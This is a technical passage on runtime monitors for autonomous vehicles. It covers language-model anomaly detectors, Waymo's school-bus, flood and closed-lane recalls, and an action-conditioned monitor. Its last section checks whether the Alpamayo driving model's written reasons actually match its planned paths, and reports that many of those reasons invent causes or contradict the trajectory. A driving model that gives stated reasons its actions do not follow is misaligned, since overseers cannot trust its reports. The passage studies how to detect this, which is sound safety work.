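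1. A detector called OWL-ViT, which can search an image for anything a programmer describes in words, looked for phrases that combine an object with a place, such as a car "near the road".
2. A program put the phrases it found into a prompt.
3. The language model answered four questions about each object: whether it is common, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
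4. The model labelled each object, and then the whole scene, as normal or an anomaly.

The prompt included a worked example in which a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon is labeled an anomaly because the car could mistake the balloon for a green light. Nobody wrote a rule about trucks that carry traffic lights, so the model had to draw on its training. The model was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

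The researchers rebuilt the truck and the billboard in the CARLA simulator, and added scenes with an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train in the next lane. The simulated car obeyed every stop sign and traffic light it detected. Unlike the real Tesla behind the truck, it braked, stopping in places such as the middle of an intersection.

The test contained 50 anomalies and 1,585 observations with nothing unusual in view. For comparison, the researchers tried two statistical detectors. SCOD estimates how uncertain the object detector is, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of normal driving.

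| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with corrected object lists | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |

The counting rule favours high recall. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was in view, but every normal observation counted separately. An anomaly that stayed in view for five seconds gave the monitor ten chances, so random alarms at a rate of 22% would catch 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%, of these anomalies. The language model probably did better than chance, because the Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false-alarm rate and caught only half as many anomalies. The result with corrected lists is stronger evidence, because random alarms at a rate of 8% would catch about 57% of anomalies in ten chances, and the model caught all 50.

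The corrected lists also show that most of the errors came from OWL-ViT. It was trained on real photographs, and in CARLA's artificial images it sometimes described an ordinary stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard. The language model then raised an alarm about a billboard that didn't exist, which was reasonable given the description. On drives past ordinary traffic lights, 46% of observations set off a false alarm, or nearly one a second.

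The language model did not help find mistakes by the car's object detector. It raised an alarm in 9% of the cases where the detector was wrong and 42% of the cases where the detector was right. SCOD caught 80% of the mistakes with a similar rate of false alarms. The prompt does not include the detector's output, so the language model cannot compare that output with the scene. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of monitor together.

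### When the order of a list changes the verdict

Some errors came from the language model itself. It flagged "a building by the road" because the building might block the car's view, although it had accepted similar buildings in other scenes. It also accepted a stop sign on a billboard because an autonomous vehicle should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Rearranging the objects in these two prompts reversed both verdicts.

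The order of a list does not affect whether a road is safe, so at least one verdict in each pair must be wrong. The model's reasons also tended to copy the wording of the worked examples in the prompt. A reader could easily mistake these reasons for an analysis of the scene.

A second experiment raises a different doubt, about whether confusing scenes are also the dangerous ones. A robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls, and in 250 runs the researchers added an object that looked like a block or a bowl. The language model flagged 216 of these scenes as confusing, in good agreement with human judgement. But the arm failed in 52% of the flagged runs and in 68% of the 34 runs the model did not flag. The arm also failed in about 30% of runs with no extra object, often for no visible reason, and a monitor that looks for confusing objects can't predict such failures.

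### A fast alarm and a slow decision

Asking a language model to reason about every frame also takes too long. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason through a scene and reply over the internet. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover almost 380 metres in that time. The researchers therefore split the monitor into a fast stage that detects unfamiliar scenes and a slow stage that decides what to do about them.

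The fast stage uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. Before the vehicle sets out, the engineers compute and store embeddings of scenes in which it has operated safely. During operation, the monitor computes the embedding e of the current scene and compares it with each stored embedding eᵢ:

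s(e) = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ| |e|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is therefore lowest when the monitor has stored a close match. In most tests, the researchers used the five closest matches instead of one.

The alarm threshold τ comes from scoring each stored scene against all the others, but not against itself, because it would match perfectly. τ is the smallest value with at least 95% of these scores at or below it. If τ is −0.90, a scene whose best match has a similarity of 0.97 scores −0.97 and passes. A scene whose best match has a similarity of only 0.80 scores −0.80, which is above the threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm.

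This statistical detector looks for rare descriptions instead of rare pixels. For example, "traffic light on a truck" is rare even though "traffic light" and "truck" are both common. At the chosen threshold, about 5% of normal scenes will set off the alarm. With ten checks a second, that would be one false alarm every two seconds on average, though neighbouring frames would probably trigger together. The design can tolerate some false alarms because an alarm only starts the slow stage, in which a larger model either dismisses the anomaly or chooses a fallback from a list.

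### Keeping the fallbacks available

A fallback is useless once the vehicle can no longer carry it out. Sinha and colleagues address this with model predictive control, in which a computer plans the next few seconds of movement, carries out the first step and then plans again.

Their computer makes one ordinary plan and a recovery plan for each available fallback. Every recovery plan must end in a region where the vehicle can remain safe, such as on the ground in an open field. If K is the longest time the slow model should need, the recovery plans must also have identical commands u for the first K steps:

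uⁱ(t + k) = uʲ(t + k), for all recovery plans i and j and for k = 0, …, K

After an alarm, the vehicle follows this shared stretch so that it can still reach every fallback on the list when the model's answer arrives. A drone controlled this way slows down and descends while it waits, then speeds up again if the model classifies the anomaly as harmless.

The researchers simulated 500 drone flights with a dangerous anomaly. With their method, the drone reached the region chosen by the language model in every flight. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the model's delay in answering succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that began to plan a recovery only after the model answered succeeded in 15%. This is strong evidence that the planner has to allow for the delay, but success here means reaching the chosen region, whether or not the choice was right. In a separate test on written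 scenarios for a flying taxi, GPT-4 ordered a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

The guarantee also depends on K. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, far less time than GPT-4 took when the researchers timed it. They used the faster GPT-3.5 for flights with a real drone and set K at 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of the replies in a trial of 500 queries. None of the replies during the flights came late, but about one in twenty would be late over many alarms. Sinha and colleagues leave for future work how to choose a fallback when a reply is late.

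### How familiar the road must be

On the flying-taxi scenarios, the fast stage classified 93% correctly using an embedding model with 110 million parameters, compared with 86% for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. But the stored scenes covered almost every kind of normal object in the test. Accuracy fell when they covered fewer, and real roads have far more kinds of normal object than any list could include.

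On the simulated truck and billboard scenes, a larger embedding model reached 94% accuracy with corrected object lists and at best 70% with the detector's own output. Embeddings made directly from the images avoid the detector. They worked well on familiar routes, but their false alarms rose from 5% to 57% when the store contained no scenes from the test routes. The text version's false alarms also rose on the new routes, from 5% to 19%, although Sinha and colleagues write that this version is unaffected by visual appearance.

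### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have changed each part of this design. FORTRESS, a system introduced in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), replaces the fixed list of fallbacks. During normal operation, it uses large models at a low rate to identify safe goals and anticipate failures, so that it can quickly plan a route to one of those goals after an alarm. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), FORTRESS treats a fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure state. This test doesn't cover failures that nobody has anticipated.

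*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) adapts the fast alarm to ships. GPT-4o summarises each camera image in one sentence about hazards to navigation, and the monitor compares the embedding of that sentence with stored embeddings. After an alarm, the ship begins a fallback manoeuvre, which a person can override. The monitor can't make the comparison until GPT-4o has produced its sentence, but this delay is probably less of a problem for a ship than for a car.

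*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) combines embeddings with written rules. Engineers state a rule about the order of events, for example that a gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box, and the monitor compares embeddings to decide whether each condition holds. The rule is easy to inspect, but the comparison may be unreliable because situations that the rule treats differently can have similar embeddings. For example, Sinha and colleagues found in their own data that the descriptions of a flying bird and a swarming flock are very similar, although only the flying bird is normal for an air taxi.

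Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has built a similar division between fast and slow components into the driving system itself. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component, which combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model for rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A separate program on board then checks the planned trajectory. Waymo gives no error rates for the model or the check, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

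Scene judgements have also improved. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) splits the question of whether a scene is unusual into four layers covering the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment. In a comparison of 33 vision-language models, this structure gave much better results than a single open question, with 89.6% recall and 88.0% accuracy. The researchers then used the method to label 9,640 driving images and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 90.8% recall and 93.8% accuracy. The model is small enough to run without a cloud service, but they have not yet tested it on video or in a moving vehicle.

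### Four models and twelve real scenes

Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared four language models on 12 real scenes that had confused autonomous vehicles. They used OWL-ViT to describe each scene and asked each model for a verdict and a confidence score. These are three of the scenes:

| Scene | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Nemotron 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
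|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck carrying traffic lights | 85% | 60% | 18% | 85% |
| Officer directing traffic by hand | 85% | 5% | 82% | 10% |
| Train wagons at a level crossing | 90% | 95% | 80% | 95% |

The models received the same descriptions and the same prompt, yet all four gave a score above 50% in only 6 of the 12 scenes. Larger models didn't always score above 50% more often. Llama, with 8 billion parameters, did so in 11 scenes, and Nemotron, with 70 billion, did so in 9. An alarm set at 50% confidence would therefore go off in different scenes depending on the model.

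The test was also easier than a real road. The researchers gave OWL-ViT a list of phrases to search for, including "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights" and descriptions of the other anomalies. On the road, nobody can add the right phrase in advance. The test included no normal scenes, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and a program that always answered "anomaly" would have had a perfect score.

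### From 25 seconds to half a second

Runwal and colleagues, whose semantic observer gives a one-word verdict, fed the images directly to a vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason1-7B. Without optimisation, the model took about 25 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card. They reduced this to about 0.5 seconds by storing the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 and by using FlashAttention2, a program that does one of the model's main calculations in small blocks to avoid moving large tables in and out of memory.

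The timings on video suggest that compression contributed very little to this gain. All three versions below used FlashAttention2 and differed only in how they stored the weights:

| Weights | Hazards caught | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 77.3% | 0.485 |
| 8-bit | 75.8% | 0.787 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 10.6% | 0.436 |

NF4 compression saved about 0.05 seconds but made the model miss most of the hazards. The 8-bit version was slower than the uncompressed one because the graphics card had to do extra conversions. Compression does save memory, which could determine whether the model fits on a car's computer. Seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits. The paper attributes the half-second figure to another 4-bit format, NVFP4, but its accuracy tables list only NF4.

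On still images, the same NF4 format had looked like the best choice. It caught 47.0% of the damaged roads, slightly more than the 8-bit version, and it was faster. But on video, it answered "normal" or gave no alarm in 221 of 246 cases. Testing the compressed model only on photographs would not have revealed this problem. Runwal and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they conclude that nobody should use NF4 in a video monitor.

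The recall of 47.0% is far below the near-perfect score of FCDD, the pixel-based detector, but FCDD had probably learned to tell the two photograph collections apart. Every damaged road came from one collection and every clean road from the other, so the colour of the light could predict the answer as well as a crack could, and FCDD's training did not favour cracks over lighting. A fairer test would use damaged and clean roads photographed by the same cameras.

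Cosmos had no training on either collection, so it couldn't learn this shortcut. Its results were still weak, with recall and specificity averaging 54.7% on the still images, where guessing would give 50%, and 65.3% on video with 16-bit weights. The still images mostly test whether the model notices cracks and potholes, so they provide little evidence of how it handles trucks with traffic lights. A later paper by part of the same team, *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), judges the car's action as well as the scene.

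### What a language model adds to written rules

The main advantage of language models is that they can handle a wider range of objects. Gilpin's monitor needed a table of what each kind of thing can do, and it rejected nouns that ConceptNet did not link to a suitable category. Elhafsi and colleagues used the same prompt for a truck, a billboard and an elephant, and the model caught every anomaly in the test when the descriptions were accurate.

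A written rule could also have caught the truck. Traffic lights that control a junction don't move along the road, and an object-tracking program could check this in a few milliseconds. But an engineer would probably think of that rule only after seeing the video. The language model's advantage is greatest for scenes that nobody has recorded yet, which are also the hardest to include in a test.

Engineers who use a language model instead of rules give up some repeatability. A rule gives the same verdict whatever order the facts come in. Engineers can set a language model to give the same answer to the same prompt, but a harmless change to the prompt can still reverse the answer, and a new version of the model may answer differently. They would need to repeat the tests after every such change, including a change in how the model is compressed.

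A language model's reasons are also harder to check. When Gilpin's monitor called a hamburger an animal, its explanation included the false link from ConceptNet, so an engineer could find and delete it. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, not a record of the calculation that produced the verdict. If the model accepts a stop sign on a billboard, engineers have no single fact to correct. They can change the prompt or retrain the model, but either change may affect its verdicts on other scenes.

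Delay is the easiest of these losses to reduce, as the cut from 25 seconds to half a second shows. Engineers can also avoid the problem by running the language model after the drive, when 25 seconds per frame would not matter. The model could search recorded journeys for strange scenes, and people could turn the ones that really are strange into rules or test cases for the car. A false alarm would take a reviewer a minute or two to dismiss.

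## Checking what a robotaxi did against what the scene required

Since 2022, officials and reporters in the United States have documented driverless cars passing stopped school buses, driving into floodwater and entering fire scenes. The most detailed records concern Waymo's robotaxis. In several of these cases, the car's software recognised the hazard but chose the wrong action.

### Stopped school buses

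Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a software defect, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

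Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September it rolled out a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. This was a system failure, because the car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, and the feature for giving way to buses had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed.

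Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. It knew of no collisions and 12 citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. But citations undercount the violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents that the Austin school district alone had documented.

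Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reported a total of 23 in Austin by late January.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, so a program that treats other drivers' behaviour as evidence could have made the same mistake.

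In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

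### Floods, fires and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because their software might let them drive onto flooded roads. The final remedy was still under development as of NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, dated 11 May 2026. In the meantime, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads that were likely to flood.

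In June 2022, a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise drove over a hose that firefighters were using, according to Fortune (2023). By August 2023, the San Francisco fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023).

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA gave no count of these incidents, but it rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

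Stopping isn't always the right response to an emergency. After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, an officer had to get into an empty Waymo car and drive it out of the way of emergency crews, according to *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026).

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this may have happened because the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026. It also describes a car that briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock.

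California then banned Waymo from its freeways. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars but had not yet found a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so these mistakes are not evidence that its cars are more dangerous overall.

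### Why an unusual scene is not yet a wrong decision

A monitor that judges only the scene gives the same result whatever the car does. If it looks for unusual scenes, it would not flag a stopped school bus on a weekday morning, even when the car makes the serious mistake of driving past it. It would flag the truck carrying traffic lights, which is a very unusual sight, even though a car that follows the truck at a normal speed is doing nothing wrong.

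Adejumo and colleagues instead define an anomaly as a mismatch between the action a scene requires and the action the car takes. They wrote 112 scenarios, 42 of them based on documented incidents, and gave each one a right action and a wrong one. Some of the wrong actions are needless reactions, such as braking for brake lights in a video advertisement. The rest are missed hazards, such as driving over a fire hose. A monitor that used only the scene would give both actions in a pair the same verdict, so it would be wrong about one of them.

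### Predicting the right action before seeing the outcome

The monitor uses a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and works in three steps:

1. The model watches 2.5 seconds of video from the car's point of view, ending 2.5 seconds before the clip does. In a typical five-second clip, that is the first half. It then predicts what a good driver would do: continue, slow, stop or wait.
2. Another program estimates the car's speed and direction over the clip and sorts the motion into one of five classes: continued, slowed, stopped, waited or moved off. It describes the motion in a sentence.
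3. The model reads the sentence and applies a fixed rule to decide whether the motion fits its prediction.

Hiding the outcome matters because a model that sees a car stop may infer that the car had a reason to. The precaution isn't perfect, since a car may have started to brake before the cut-off.

The rule accepts these combinations and treats every other one as an anomaly:

| Predicted action | Accepted motion |
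|---|---|
| Continue | Continued or slowed |
| Slow | Continued or slowed |
| Stop | Stopped or waited |
| Wait | Waited |

If ê is the predicted action, M(ê) is the set of motions in its row, and c is the class of the car's actual motion, then:

anomaly ⇔ c ∉ M(ê)

The symbol ∉ means "is not in".

The model uses its training to predict what the robotaxi should do, and the engineers write the rule that compares this prediction with the car's estimated motion. When the monitor's verdict is wrong, they can check whether the predicted action, the estimated motion or the comparison caused the error.

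### A stop sign on a billboard

In one test clip, a car on a freeway approaches an overhead billboard that shows a stop sign. Using the early part of the video, the model reasons that nobody would mount a real stop sign above a free-flowing freeway, so it infers that the sign "is only an image" and predicts "continue".

According to the motion description, the car slowed from about 45 mph to a complete stop. The motion is therefore classed as "stopped", which is not in the set {continued, slowed}, so the monitor reports an anomaly. If the car had kept going, the class would have been "continued" and the verdict normal, even though the billboard would be just as strange.

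The written explanation is useful here because it includes the predicted action. An engineer who disagrees with the verdict can see that the monitor predicted the car would continue.

The comparison hardly needs the model. The model applied the rule correctly in 180 of the 181 clips where its prediction was acceptable, but a few lines of ordinary code could do so every time. The motion is described in a sentence mainly because the model handled raw numbers poorly. On 80 development clips, the monitor judged 54 correctly when the model received the rule with a list of speeds and directions, and 67 when the sentence replaced the list.

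### Results on generated video

Adejumo and colleagues couldn't stage enough dangerous driving to test the monitor, so they generated the videos with an AI model called Cosmos 3. The main test used 235 clips from 15 groups of related scenarios, with the car doing the wrong thing in 110 and the right thing in 125. For comparison, they also tested a single-stage judge that used the same vision-language model but gave its verdict directly from the video, without the description of the motion or the rule.

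| Measure | Two-stage monitor | Single-stage judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Recall | 0.773 | 0.536 |
| Specificity | 0.880 | 0.928 |

The two-stage monitor caught 85 of the 110 anomalies, 26 more than the single-stage judge, but raised 15 false alarms compared with the judge's 9. The two-stage monitor is the better choice if a missed anomaly does more harm than a false alarm.

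The comparison doesn't show why the two-stage monitor did better. That monitor differs from the single-stage judge in three ways: it makes a separate prediction, receives an explicit description of the motion, and uses the written rule. Adejumo and colleagues also tried more than 30 wordings of one important instruction on these same clips before choosing one. The instruction tells the model to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them. Both monitors used it, so both would probably score lower on new clips.

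The 235 clips are also less varied than their number suggests, because many show the same scenario with different weather, lighting or scenery. One group of 31 clips, which shows a mural, had a large effect on the results. The reported results for this group come from a variant of the monitor in which people marked the moment of decision in each clip, so that the video could end there instead of at a fixed time. This variant judged 193 of the 235 clips correctly, compared with 195 for the main version. It got only 10 of the 31 mural clips right, while the single-stage judge got 19. On the other 204 clips, the variant was about 90% accurate and the single-stage judge about 76%. A different choice of scenarios could therefore have changed the result substantially in either direction.

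An experiment with extra training supports the same conclusion. When the researchers trained the model on some clips and tested it on others from the same scenarios, accuracy was 93.6%. When they tested it on whole groups of scenes left out of the training, accuracy fell to about 73%, which was worse than with no extra training. The model had apparently learned the particular scenarios rather than a general way to judge them.

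### Needless reactions and missed hazards

The variant with marked decision times also shows which anomalies the monitor misses:

| Type of anomaly | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Needless reaction | 65 of 70 | 92.9% |
| Missed hazard | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |

The monitor was very good at recognising when a car had reacted to something harmless, but it missed more than half of the cases where a car ignored a real danger. The overall recall of 77% looks fairly high because needless reactions made up 64% of the anomalies in the test. The school buses, the flood and the fire hose were all real dangers that a car ignored. If every anomaly were of that kind, recall would be closer to 48%.

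The instruction about pictures may be part of the reason. It helps the model dismiss a stop sign on a billboard, but it could also make the model dismiss a real hazard that looks odd. This is only a guess, because the published results don't separate the instruction's effects on the two kinds of anomaly.

### The rule applied to real incidents

The real incidents show what the rule can and can't catch, assuming that the model predicts the right action:

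| Incident | Required action | Actual motion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus with its stop arm out | Wait | Moved off | Anomaly |
| Flooded road | Stop | Slowed | Anomaly |
| Fire hose in use | Stop | Continued | Anomaly |
| Police rolling roadblock | Slow | Continued | Normal |

The rule misses the roadblock because it treats "continue" and "slow" as the same. A car that fails to slow for a hazard passes the check unless the hazard required a full stop. A car that brakes sharply from 60 to 30 mph because of a video advertisement and then drives on also passes, although the driver behind might crash into it. Adejumo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would label such a case normal even when their own scenario lists it as an anomaly.

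The rule also doesn't account for steering. A car approaching a closed lane should usually move into an open one, but the model's only options are continue, slow, stop and wait. The robotaxi blocking the emergency crews in Dallas needed to get out of the way. If the model's output were "stop" because of the emergency, the parked car would satisfy the rule.

The rule has a different problem with the school bus. As published, it doesn't accept "moved off" for any predicted action. It would correctly flag a car that sets off while the stop arm is still out, but it would also flag one that waits until the arm has folded in. Adding "moved off" to the motions accepted for "continue" would fix this, provided that the model had detected the arm folding in before it made its prediction.

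In the flood case, the monitor would catch the car's mistake only if the model predicted "stop" rather than "slow". In a preliminary test on 72 clips, Qwen predicted exactly the right action in only 31, the best result among eight models. Many of its errors wouldn't change the verdict, because the rule treats "continue" and "slow" the same. The coarse categories therefore make the monitor more accurate in the test, but they also hide how often it misjudges what a scene requires.

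It can even reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If the model mistook the billboard for a real stop sign and predicted "stop", a car that only slowed down would still count as an anomaly, and an accuracy score would treat that as a success.

### Reviewing a drive after it has ended

The monitor compares its prediction with motion that has already happened, so it can't prevent the mistake it reports. It is also slow. In the variant with marked decision times, the median delay was 46.9 seconds on an H200 data-centre graphics card, and one clip in ten took more than 110 seconds. A car at 40 mph would travel more than 800 metres during the median delay.

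Delay matters much less in a review of recorded drives. Waymo's school-bus defect first appeared on 22 September 2025, and the company began installing the fix 44 days later. A monitor that found similar events in the recordings might have revealed the pattern sooner. It could also have shown whether the fix was working, which NHTSA was still trying to determine a year later.

But reviewing everything would take a lot of computing power. Running six clips at a time, the card finished one about every 10 seconds, and most clips lasted 5 seconds. At that rate, reviewing all of one car's driving in real time would take two such cards.

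The monitor would also raise too many false alarms. At the rates in the main test, if 1 event in 1,000 were anomalous, there would be roughly 155 false alarms for each real one. A program that costs less to run would have to select the clips first, for example those in which the car passed a school bus or asked a remote worker for help. If 1 selected clip in 20 were anomalous, there would be about three false alarms for each real one, which a team of reviewers could probably manage. Adejumo and colleagues have not tested any automatic selection or tried the monitor on real video.

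To prevent a mistake, a monitor would have to compare the required action with the car's planned path before the car follows it. The same rule could work, because a plan to drive through floodwater can be sorted into the same classes as the drive itself. But the model would have to make its prediction within a second or two and recognise far more than half of the real hazards.

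## Checking a driving model's stated reasons against its planned path

To judge a trajectory before the car follows it, a monitor needs a statement of what the car should do. Adejumo and colleagues got this statement from a second model that watched the video. Some vision-language-action driving models, which take images and text and output movements, supply their own statement by writing a short reason before each trajectory, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) raises an alarm if the trajectory doesn't carry out the manoeuvre stated in that reason.

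Their test model is Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters and came out in March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B*. NVIDIA presents the model's written reasons as a way to move beyond "black-box" planning. Gilpin's monitors produced reasons for their own verdicts, whereas here the reasons come from the system being checked.

### How the model produces a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which the 1.5 version shares. A language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a sentence linking a driving decision to its cause. A second network, the action expert, then outputs a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. It uses both the sentence and the language model's internal data about the images and motion, so the images can influence the path directly.

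For each training example, people or a language model chose at most one decision about speed and one about direction from a list of 15, then named causes visible in the previous two seconds. After learning to imitate these examples, the model could still invent causes or write a reason that contradicted its path, so NVIDIA's researchers added reinforcement learning. Part of the reward was 1 if the reason and the path agreed on both speed and direction, according to a set of rules, and 0 otherwise.

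### Whether the reason is good enough to use

Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories in AlpaSim, a simulator that runs the model in scenes reconstructed from real drives. Annotators first judged each reason without looking at the trajectory. A reason c in a scene o counted as reliable only if it met three conditions:

reliable(c, o) ⇔ grounded(c, o) ∧ safe(c, o) ∧ coherent(c, o)

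A reason is grounded if the images support every claim it makes about the scene, safe if the proposed manoeuvre is safe, and coherent if the claims justify the manoeuvre.

Fifty of the 150 reasons failed. Of these, 43 made a claim that the scene did not support, such as that a vehicle in the next lane was "directly ahead". Seven proposed something unsafe, including a move left towards an oncoming car, and six were incoherent. Six of the 50 failed two conditions.

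Reliability varied a lot between decisions:

| Decision | Reliable reasons |
|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 |
| Keep to a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Adjust speed to find a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

The model did well when the relevant facts were directly visible, and badly when it had to infer whether a lane or gap was available. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so one in three is not the error rate on ordinary roads. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone. A second annotator labelled ten pairs and agreed with the first on the reliability of nine.

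The annotators then compared the 100 reliable reasons with their trajectories and found 26 that did not match. That left 74 of the 150 pairs, just under half, with both a reliable reason and a path that carried it out.

### Three ways to compare a sentence with a path

The sentence describes a manoeuvre in words, while the path is a list of coordinates. Yu and colleagues built three monitors to compare them.

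The label-matching monitor uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to turn the sentence into labels such as "steer left". It turns the path into labels from the same list by applying thresholds to speed, acceleration and curvature. The sentence and path match only if every label from the sentence appears in the path, in the same order. This rule is a reconstruction of the one in NVIDIA's training reward and may differ from it in detail.

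The second monitor gives the sentence and the path's raw coordinates to a language model, the judge, which can interpret phrases that are missing from the dictionary. The judge receives the position, speed and acceleration for every 0.8 seconds of the path. It scores how well the sentence matches the path on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

The third monitor also gives the judge the path's position relative to the lane. From a detailed map, a program lists the routes the car could take and picks the one that the path follows most closely. If e(k, j) is the sideways distance between point k of the path and the centre of route j, the program picks the route j with the smallest value of

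Σₖ e(k, j)²

A path that takes a wrong turn would still closely fit the lane it turns into, so the judge's prompt also includes how far the chosen route turns.

### A left nudge on a right-hand bend

In the trash-bin example, the lane bends to the right. The raw coordinates measure sideways movement from a straight line along the car's initial heading, so they put the end of the path 6.58 metres to the right, which looks like the opposite of a left nudge. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the second monitor raised a false alarm.

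Relative to the lane, the car starts 0.96 metres to the right of the centre and ends 0.54 metres to the left of it. Counting left as positive, the change is

0.54 − (−0.96) = 1.50 m

The car moves a metre and a half to the left within a road that curves to the right. The same judge correctly accepted the path when it was also given these figures.

### Accuracy and delay

Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on the 100 reliable reasons and summarised the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one score that is high only when both are high:

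F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Raw coordinates | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Raw coordinates | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Raw coordinates | Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Raw coordinates | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 |
| With lane position | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
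| With lane position | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
| With lane position | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| With lane position | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

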